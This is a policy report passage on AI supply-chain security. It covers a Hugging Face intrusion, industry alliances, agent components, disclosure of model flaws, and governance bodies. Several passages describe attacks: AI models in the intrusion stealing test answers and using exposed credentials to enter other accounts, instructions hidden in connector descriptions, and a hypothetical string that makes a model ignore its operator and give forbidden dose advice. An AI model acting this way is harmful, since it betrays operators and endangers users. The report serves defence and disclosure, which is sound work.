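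Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it checked its published software and found it clean. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI (2026) described the theft of test answers from Hugging Face's database and did not mention changes to published models. A week later it added that the models behind the intrusion had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

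The intrusion does not seem to have affected the hub's users, but most of them have to take Hugging Face's word for that. Users can verify it themselves only for models that publishers signed with their own keys before uploading, by checking the signatures.

The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the machines processing it, as pickle files can also do. Hugging Face has since closed the routes this dataset used.

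### How the investigation became an argument for open models

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the credentials in the log never left the company.

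Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

NVIDIA took the argument further in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, writing that the incident showed why defenders need powerful open systems. It asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warned that blanket restrictions would weaken defence. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models, because companies that run their own models need chips.

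The incident supports Hugging Face's advice well. It is only one case, but any filter that screens requests by their content will have trouble with an investigator who needs to submit malware. Providers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. But approved defenders would still have to send sensitive logs to another company, and the provider decides whom to approve. Defenders who run a large open-weight model themselves avoid both problems but need expensive hardware. Some commenters on Hugging Face's post wondered whether a small organisation could run a good enough model.

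The incident is much weaker evidence on whether governments should restrict open models. Attackers too can run an open-weight model without a provider's filters. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, but OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for a test, so the attack is poor evidence about the risks of open or closed models after release.

NVIDIA presents the choice between open and closed defences as one for "the United States and its partners" and does not mention that GLM-5.2 is Chinese. If the House chairs' proposed ban on Chinese models covered incident response, a power company could not use GLM-5.2 as Hugging Face did and would need a similarly capable model from outside China.

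### Who joined the alliance

NVIDIA announced the alliance on 27 July with roughly two dozen founding members. By 4 August it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and Mistral, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as Visa and DoorDash. The research group EleutherAI is also a member. NVIDIA's list includes no university or government body, although the alliance invites researchers and governments to join.

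OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were not among the founders. Amazon joined within about a week, and NVIDIA's launch post now lists Amazon as an "inaugural" partner, apparently because NVIDIA kept updating the list. The post does not list the other four. The Stack reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance in September.

None of the four seems to have given a public reason for its absence. Opposition to open-weight models cannot explain all four absences. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Meta signed an industry letter supporting such models days before the launch, and that Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, though Anthropic did not sign.

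Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are absent from the alliance, have joined other shared security projects. They helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported. In June 2026 all three joined Akrites, a project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). They may have stayed out of the alliance because it combines shared tools with a political appeal for open models, which a company that sells closed models may not want to endorse.

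Companies can use the alliance's open tools without joining. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would matter more if the alliance began to set requirements, because they supply many of the models that agents run on.

### What the alliance has published

Members have offered a wide range of tools. These are some of them:

| Contributor | Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA | Making an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
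| Microsoft | MDASH | Using several AI agents to find and prove exploitable bugs |
| Amazon | Cedar | Writing rules about who or what may do which actions |
| Okta | Cross App Access implementations | Managing agents' identities and access |
| Red Hat | asago | Turning written policies into controls on a running system |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Distributing signed patches for open-source software |

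The alliance uses "contribution" loosely. NVIDIA's launch post also lists safetensors, which Hugging Face had already given to the PyTorch Foundation in April. For HPE, it cites work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, open-source identity projects that are older than the alliance. Bringing such tools together may help defenders find them, but it doesn't set requirements for suppliers. The invented hospital could therefore ask its software firm to use Cedar, but not to comply with the alliance.

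At launch, critics noted that the alliance had no published charter, board or timetable. It has since moved towards becoming a more formal body. On 4 August its members published for comment a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential incident reports. On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the alliance's governance, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

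At the time of the move, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a link for joining and the SAFE draft, but still no charter, board or timetable. The move should make it harder for NVIDIA to control the alliance alone. But until the rules are public, a small company cannot tell how much say it would have if it joined.

### Connectors, skills and identities

Suppose the hospital wants its chatbot to request repeat prescriptions as well as answer questions. The chatbot then becomes an agent and needs several new components:

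- **A connector** to the pharmacy's system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic created.
- **A skill**, which is a package of instructions and scripts that the agent loads when it needs them, for example to check whether two medicines interact.
- **An identity**, so that the pharmacy's system knows which agent is making a request and for whom.
- **A sandbox**, an isolated environment in which the agent can run code without reaching the hospital's other systems.

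Each component may come from a different supplier and carry its own risks. A connector describes its functions in text that the model reads, so an attacker can hide instructions there. A skill can contain scripts, so it may run harmful code on the user's machine, much as a pickle file can.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts many of the common formats for these components. It began in December 2025 with three projects, including MCP. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had ten projects, with Agent Skills from Anthropic and OpenSandbox from Alibaba among the new ones. It also hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Chinese and American developers therefore already have a place to work together on agent components, though Western regulators have no formal role in it.

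These projects mainly help products work together, and most of the security advice comes from other groups. CoSAI published guidance on MCP in January 2026 that sorts the threats into categories and recommends controls for each. It had earlier issued three general principles for secure agents, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* describes as central to the coalition's first year of work. OWASP, the non-profit behind CycloneDX, publishes lists of the ten most important risks in a given area. Its list for agents includes compromised tools and other supply chain flaws.

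### Where the advice overlaps and conflicts

The groups largely agree that an agent should have an identity of its own that other systems can verify. Without one, an agent may act under an employee's account, and the pharmacy cannot tell which of the two made a request. But the groups are promoting different tools:

| Tool | Promoted by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | The alliance, through HPE | Which program is running inside an organisation's systems |
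| Cross App Access | The alliance, through Okta | Which applications an agent may use, under the organisation's control |
| Agent Name Service | The Linux Foundation | Which agent this is on the wider internet, using the domain name system |

The tools do different jobs, so the hospital might need all three. The alliance and the Linux Foundation do not seem to have published a guide to combining them. A supplier could say it has "verified agent identity" after adopting any one of them.

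The conflict is more direct over components that change. OWASP advises users to pin the versions of an agent's tools and check their hashes, which would also have protected LiteLLM's users in March. Agent Skills makes it easy for an agent to load a skill on demand, and the Agent Name Service makes it easy to look up another agent that nobody at the hospital has reviewed. Both are riskier than using pinned tools, and a bill of materials written beforehand would list neither the skill nor the other agent.

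The hospital could let its agent choose only from an approved list, but this would remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. The SAFE draft leans towards the strict approach. THE Journal reports that the draft's possible recommendations include blocking network access by default and permitting only listed targets. Those limits seem right for an agent that can request medicines but may be unnecessary for one that only searches public web pages.

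### TRACE and its several hosts

A specification called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence) could show what an agent did after it started running. The security company OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

TRACE relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area of memory, which even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware. TRACE combines this evidence with a record of the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* compares the combined record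 to a tamper-resistant receipt.

With such a receipt, the hospital could check that the agent ran the agreed version of the model and that a rule requiring a pharmacist's approval was switched on. A bill of materials describes only what the supplier delivered. But the receipt, like a signature, would not show that the model or its skills were safe.

TRACE also builds on other groups' work. The June draft, agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a place for tool calls made through MCP or Agent2Agent and another for an AI bill of materials in SPDX or CycloneDX. A supplier could therefore reuse records it already keeps.

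Responsibility for the text is less clear. The June draft was meant for the Agentic AI Foundation. Middle East AI News reports that by August the Linux Foundation was to govern TRACE, while CoSAI, which belongs to a different parent organisation, hosted the technical work. This arrangement lets cloud and chip specialists work with a group that already writes security guidance, but a company that wants to propose a change may not know whom to ask or whose patent rules apply. The draft's Creative Commons licence covers only copyright, so it doesn't settle the patent question.

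### Whether so many groups help

Small groups of willing companies can move quickly. The alliance published the SAFE draft eight days after its launch, and TRACE went from a public draft to a neutral host in about two months. The European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act is still unfinished more than two years after work began. Agents are changing so fast that a standard that takes that long might describe products few people still use.

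Separate groups can also try different ideas before anyone has to choose between them. Safetensors and MCP each began at one company and later moved to a neutral host. A committee that had to agree on a single format at the start might have chosen a worse one or taken years to decide.

However, the groups draw on many of the same companies. Of CoSAI's 11 premier sponsors at its first anniversary, at least six are also in the alliance: IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Zscaler. The overlap should help prevent direct contradictions between their texts. But the same specialists may have to attend meetings of several groups, and smaller organisations have to choose one or join none. The people who discussed the British code complained of consultation fatigue before most of these groups existed.

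Overlapping guidance is a harder problem for buyers. A large bank can pay someone to compare CoSAI's guidance with OWASP's lists and the alliance's tools. A hospital probably can't, so its software firm may choose whichever guidance it already meets. Overlapping tools do less damage, since the firm can switch scanners without renegotiating its contracts. There is therefore a good case for the groups to compete on tools but agree on a short list of requirements and common terms.

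The Linux Foundation has started another body, the Appia Foundation, that could help with this. It plans a common framework in which companies assess only the parts relevant to their role. The Linux Foundation says a supplier's evidence would then pass to its customers, so the software firm could reuse an assessment of the original model instead of starting again. But if CoSAI, OWASP and the alliance don't connect their own advice to it, the hospital will have one more framework to compare.

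## Sharing reports of flaws and incidents

Whichever framework the hospital chooses, people will keep finding flaws in its components after delivery. A reporting norm sets out whom the finder should warn, what to tell them and when to publish. Independent researchers matter more for this norm than for any other, because they find many of the flaws and usually have no contract with the supplier. Reporting works fairly well for ordinary software but much less well for AI models. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose attacks they have suffered.

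### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the supplier, with instructions for reproducing it.
2. If the flaw affects several suppliers, or the supplier doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.
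3. The supplier confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The researcher stays silent for an agreed period, often a few months.
4. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, which the American non-profit MITRE runs.
5. The supplier releases the patch, and the CVE entry lists the affected versions. The researcher can then publish and take the credit.
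6. Users compare the catalogue with their own software, ideally with the help of an SBOM, and install the patch.

The time limit is a compromise. It gives the supplier a chance to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw, but the supplier cannot keep the report secret indefinitely.

AI is straining this process. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that a model can find suspected flaws very quickly, but maintainers must still check whether each is real and exploitable. The public catalogues have also become less informative. NIST now adds context to only some known flaws, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat reports, blames cuts in federal staff and funding.

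### Where the process breaks down for AI

Companies do not agree on what counts as a flaw in a model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 96 vendors, or 36%, had no way to report a flaw at all, and only 48 mentioned AI risks. The policies that did address AI accepted some kinds of report much more often than others:

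| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) | 80% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 17% |

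The hospital would probably worry most about false statements about doses, but vendors are least likely to accept reports of these. Their reluctance is understandable, since every language model makes mistakes, even without an attacker. But a researcher who finds a question that reliably produces a dangerous dose still needs somewhere to report it.

Fixing a model is also harder than patching a program. The developer can train it further or add a filter, but a slightly different version of the same trick may still work. Google has said that jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right, a developer should not refuse a report just because the fix will be slow.

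It may also be unclear who should fix the flaw. If the hospital's chatbot recommends a wrong dose, the cause could lie in the original model, the fine-tuning, the filter or the patient records. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the team they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The forms range from 7 questions to 53, so a researcher who wants to warn several companies has to start again each time. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

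CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gains tens of thousands of entries a year. The AI Vulnerability Database is one attempt at an equivalent for AI. It gives each flaw a number and a short description, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

### A flaw in a model with 1,000 descendants

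Suppose a researcher finds a string of meaningless characters that makes OpenBase-8B, the invented model behind the hospital's chatbot, ignore its operator's instructions. A patient who types the string can get advice on doses that the hospital has told the chatbot never to give. Other people have published 1,000 models derived from OpenBase-8B, and the string works on all of them. The researcher tells the original developer, which starts work on a fix and tries to warn the others. With invented but plausible figures, the result after 90 days might be:

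| Derived models | Number |
|---|---|
| Published | 1,000 |
| Name OpenBase-8B as an ancestor | 600 |
| Have an owner who answers the warning | 240 |
| Have a fixed version after 90 days | 120 |

If the researcher publishes now, 880 models will still be vulnerable. Correcting OpenBase-8B doesn't fix the models derived from it, because each has its own altered copy of the weights. With an ordinary library, each program that uses it could install the new version.

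The fix has to pass through four parties in turn. The developer retrains the model, the volunteer compresses it again, the software firm repeats the fine-tuning and has pharmacists check the answers, and the hospital tests the result. If each step takes three weeks, the hospital is safe after 84 days, six days before publication. If the volunteer has lost interest, the fix stops there unless the software firm notices and compresses the model itself.

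A researcher who finds a string that triggers a flaw in a model has no good time to publish it. Publication lets every deployer block the string with a filter, which is much quicker than retraining the model, but it also gives the string to attackers. The developer of a closed model can change it for all users at once, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

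*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to reach more of the people affected by a flaw. A coordination centre would label each report, and companies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3". The software firm could subscribe to "OpenBase-8B" and receive the warning even if the researcher had never heard of its chatbot. This works well for derived models because the firm knows which model it started from. But an attacker could subscribe too, so the centre would have to vet perhaps thousands of subscribers before sending them details of an unfixed flaw.

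### One form for many recipients

After their comparison, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool meant to spare researchers repeated paperwork. Researchers indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing such material can be a crime, the tool directs those cases to the proper authorities. In other cases, the researcher fills in between six and 30 fields. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and, if the researcher wishes, sends it to the relevant developers, agencies and databases. It keeps no copy, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

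The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, CERT/CC and MITRE helped with the design, and several of the organisations consulted have agreed to connect their systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FLARE-AI can already send reports into CERT/CC's process, but they say it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. A report on OpenBase-8B would therefore reach its developer, but probably not the software firm or the hospital.

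### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for flaws often means breaking the developer's terms of service. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, to see whether the safeguards hold, looks much like someone who wants the weapon. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue.

In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. The policy does not stop companies from suing them, and it may not cover all AI research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

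Companies can make such a promise without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they can do so by contract, on condition that researchers disclose responsibly and do not misuse what they find. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, published standard terms. Companies that adopt them agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research, under their own terms.

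Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out what the main American developers accepted in August 2026:

| Developer | Where a researcher can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks | A programme open to anyone, for its model Fable 5 | No payment; may publish once the timing is agreed; may tell other developers |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological and similar weapons | A rewards programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
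| OpenAI, for the same weapons | A rewards programme for accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | None stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | – |

Both writers do this kind of research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they would benefit from better terms. Their account of Meta is also hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which says that Meta's rewards cover catastrophic risks, though the two may be describing different programmes. In one of their examples, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced steps for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

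Confidentiality makes sense until the developer has fixed the flaw. After that, it mostly protects the developer's reputation and may stop the researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for cyberattacks shows that a developer can manage without confidentiality. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities, so outside pressure may have influenced the decision more than researchers' arguments did.

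Researchers can test an open-weight model such as OpenBase-8B on their own computers, without an account that someone could suspend. Reporting a flaw is the difficult part, because they have to find the people who use the model.

### Where companies report incidents

A flaw is a weakness that somebody might exploit, and an incident is something that has already happened. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers fund, runs an exchange that covers some of both. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them signed an agreement in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they share three kinds of information:

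- flaws in advanced models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum's *Progress Update* says they have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information.

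The exchange does little for the rest of the supply chain. Hugging Face, Mistral and Alibaba are not members of the Forum, nor are the maintainers of libraries such as LiteLLM. The Forum has deliberately limited the exchange to risks specific to the most advanced models, so it would probably not cover a stolen publishing key. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

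MITRE has run a broader scheme since 2024. Companies send it accounts of attacks on AI systems, and it removes identifying details before passing them on to the other participants. Its 53-field form is the longest that Longpre and colleagues examined. The detail helps analysts but may discourage a company from reporting during an emergency.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing centre under the US Department of Homeland Security, but the centre does not seem to have opened. A year later the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share flaws found by AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On 12 November 2026 members of a presidential task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency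 services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but they adopted no rule.

Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the agency that normally works with those industries, has no visible part in the task force. By contrast, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of protecting it. This would give AI companies access to a range of federal services.

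EU law requires some reports, including those from manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities, but there will probably be few such reports before December 2027 because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

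Compulsory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing. If a manufacturer learns from a rival in a sharing group that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, the 24-hour deadline for its first warning may start then. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty. Its members would have to report, so they benefit from narrow duties, but the problem is real. Lawmakers could reduce it by protecting what companies say in a sharing group while keeping the duty to report the incident itself.

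### Competition law, liability and an expiring statute

Competition law limits what rivals may discuss. Six companies comparing their models' dangerous capabilities could easily end up discussing when each plans to release its next model. The Forum's narrow categories and restrictions on use are partly meant to prevent this.

Fear of liability discourages companies from putting a flaw in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's own record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Ignoring an outsider's report does little to prevent this, because the outsider keeps a copy. But the same fear could well make a company reluctant to describe an incident to its competitors. Contracts are another obstacle, because the details of an attack may include a customer's data or a supplier's trade secrets.

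In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes part of this risk. It protects companies from lawsuits, including those under competition law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the government. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026).

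Bills to renew it until 2035 have support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked them because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November a coalition of 35 industry groups urged Congress to act, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

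The uncertainty has done less damage than those groups might suggest. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but he thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that had not yet started. That matters for AI because most of its sharing groups are new or still only planned.

The Act also predates today's AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. It is less clear whether the definitions cover a jailbreak that produces a dangerous recipe without breaking into any computer. Until Congress or a court settles the question, a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing such a jailbreak.

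### The "AI Security Priorities" study

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) asked experts what would do most to improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

More than 20 people from industry, government and civil society took part, but few did so at each stage. The researchers invited 30 people to an initial interview and spoke to five. Fourteen others then rated possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven more estimated the effort involved. The researchers counted existing projects themselves and calculated:

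cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

If a project scores 40 for importance and 4 for effort, and nobody is working on it, its overall score is 10. With one existing project the overall score falls to 5, and with four it falls to 2. The formula counts all existing projects equally, so a weak sharing group lowers the overall score as much as a strong one.

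The importance scores are also sensitive to single ratings. Participants rated each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of the 14 participants changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would rise by more than six points, whereas a project that everyone rated 4 would score only 10. The exact ranks mean little. It is more informative that sharing appears in the top ten on both lists. The only other priority that does is a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

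Several of the study's authors have a commercial interest in its advice. Three work for Irregular, which tests AI companies' security and ran the study with RAND, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed that the study's recommendations on auditing, testing, standards and controls on agents could help their businesses, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The disclosure does not list information sharing, so the conflict gives less reason to doubt that recommendation's ranking than the rankings of some others.

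Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated centre for AI, like those that already serve finance, energy and healthcare. They think the Forum's exchange has too few participants and too little detail on security.

### What a company gains and risks by sharing

A company that joins an exchange benefits from what other members share, but most of its risk comes from what it shares itself, so it is tempted to receive reports without contributing any. In a group of six members who know each other, the others would notice. In a centre with hundreds of members they might not, so Gekker and colleagues suggest making access depend on contributions.

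The risk also depends on what the company shares. After the LiteLLM attack in March 2026, other users urgently needed two version numbers and the address to which the malware sent stolen passwords. A victim could have shared these through a trusted centre without giving its name or saying what it had lost. Sharing such details does a company little harm and helps everyone who uses the same component, so companies should need only modest legal protection to do it.

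A victim's customers need to know which company was breached. An anonymous warning about LiteLLM would not have told a company that had sent its data to Mercor that Mercor was a victim. Companies have more reason to withhold this report than any other, because it invites lawsuits and lost business. Some of LiteLLM's victims went unnamed for months, and a voluntary exchange is unlikely to change that. The hospital would do better to use its contract with the software firm to require prompt notice of any breach, and to make the firm ask the same of its own suppliers.

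## Which bodies could host the norms, and what stands in the way of agreement

A hospital can require a supplier by contract to report breaches promptly, but it has to negotiate the same clause with every other supplier. A shared norm would save it that work if a host body wrote a sound text, kept it current and got suppliers to follow it, but no single type of host does all three well.

### Seven types of host

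These ratings are judgements based on only one or two cases of each type, so another agency or coalition could do better or worse.

| Host type | Speed | Openness to researchers and small firms | Technical expertise | Power to enforce | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub (Hugging Face) | High: can change its own defaults | Low: the company decides | High: runs the hub and a main loading library | Medium: can refuse an upload but not recall a copy | High: American and Chinese developers publish there |
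| Industry coalition (CoSAI, Open Secure AI Alliance) | High: the alliance had a draft in eight days | Medium: anyone can contribute to CoSAI, but sponsors decide | High: members build the products | Low: can only advise | Medium: members sell worldwide, but governments need not listen |
| Open-source foundation (Linux Foundation) | Medium: TRACE moved in two months, but SPDX's AI fields took about three years | High: anyone could join the SPDX calls | High: toolmakers and users write the text | Low: projects choose what to adopt | High: Chinese and American firms take part |
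| Intergovernmental group (G7) | Medium: seven months of drafting for the AI list | Low: only government experts wrote it | Medium: agencies know attacks better than suppliers' records | Low: the list is optional | Medium: seven countries, without China |
| Formal standards body (ETSI, CEN-CENELEC, ISO) | Low: the EU's AI security standard is over a year late | Medium: small members can vote in ETSI, but few can attend for years | High: companies send specialists | Medium: laws and contracts can cite its texts | High: ISO includes China, the US and Europe |
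| National agency (NIST, CISA) | Medium: CISA finished its SBOM list in a year, but NIST's AI overlays are still drafts | High: anyone can comment | Medium: relies on industry for detail | Low: advice, unless purchasing rules adopt it | Low: authority ends at the border, though allies co-sign some texts |
| Legislature (EU) | Low: high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Medium: anyone can lobby, but it takes time and money | Low: leaves the detail to others | High: can fine companies | Medium: binds foreign firms that sell in its territory |

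The bodies most open to outsiders have little power to enforce norms, while a hub can enforce them on its own site but gives outsiders no vote. This is a reason to have different bodies write and enforce the rules. For model files, an open-source foundation could write them, and the hubs and loading libraries could enforce them. Safetensors is a partial example, since Hugging Face made it a default and later gave it to the PyTorch Foundation. A similar division has worked for website certificates for more than a decade.

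### How browsers enforce the rules for website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to verify that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate issuer checks who controls the site's name and signs a certificate to confirm it. Each browser uses a list of trusted issuers and warns the user if a site's certificate comes from anyone else. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary group in which issuers (also called certificate authorities, or CAs) and browser makers agree on the rules for these certificates.

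Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava studied the Forum's ballots, a decade of its meeting records and ten interviews for *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (2024). One interviewee said issuers had no rules until 2005, when the Forum began. It achieved little before 2011, when a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and forged certificates for major websites, including Google's. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of each other. That November the Forum completed its first general rules for certificates, which it has since revised about every six months.

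The CA/Browser Forum itself cannot punish anyone, because under its *Bylaws* it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". A new rule needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes. Members discuss a proposal for at least seven days and vote for another seven. They then have 30 or 60 days to declare any patents the rule would affect, so a simple change can become final in less than two months. By the time of the study, 156 of the 192 ballots since 2013 had passed, most with almost no opposition.

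The browser makers have most of the power because certificates are of little use if browsers reject them. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months, so that outdated or wrongly issued certificates would disappear sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records seven browser makers in favour and none against, but the issuers voted it down by 20 to 11. Apple then imposed the limit anyway. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*, Apple's products would reject certificates issued from 1 September 2020 that were valid for more than 398 days. Mozilla and Google then adopted the same limit.

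A later vote went much more smoothly. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in steps to 47 days by March 2029. Members discussed and approved it in about ten weeks, with no votes against and five issuers abstaining. Issuers may have been persuaded, or they may have learned in 2020 that the browser makers would act without them.

Browser makers also enforce the rules against individual issuers. Google (2024) announced that from late 2024 Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates that Entrust had already issued continued to work, which gave website owners time to switch.

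Stricter rules would have been hard on small websites if certificates had stayed expensive and awkward to renew. The non-profit Let's Encrypt solved much of both problems by issuing certificates free and automatically. It had issued 61% of the certificates that Grindal and colleagues found in a sample of about 487,000 web addresses. They also cite research in which the share of certificates with errors fell from more than 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. The Forum was only partly responsible for this fall, because a few large issuers with very low error rates had also come to dominate the market.

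### What the certificate rules suggest for model hubs

The hub and the loading library could enforce rules for models, as browsers did for web encryption. Hugging Face has both, so it is well placed to start. It could agree with Kaggle and the biggest publishers on a few rules about file formats, signatures and records. The hubs would first warn users about models that broke the rules and later refuse to host them. Free tools should come before the requirement, as Let's Encrypt did, and Kaggle's prototype for signing models at upload is a good candidate.

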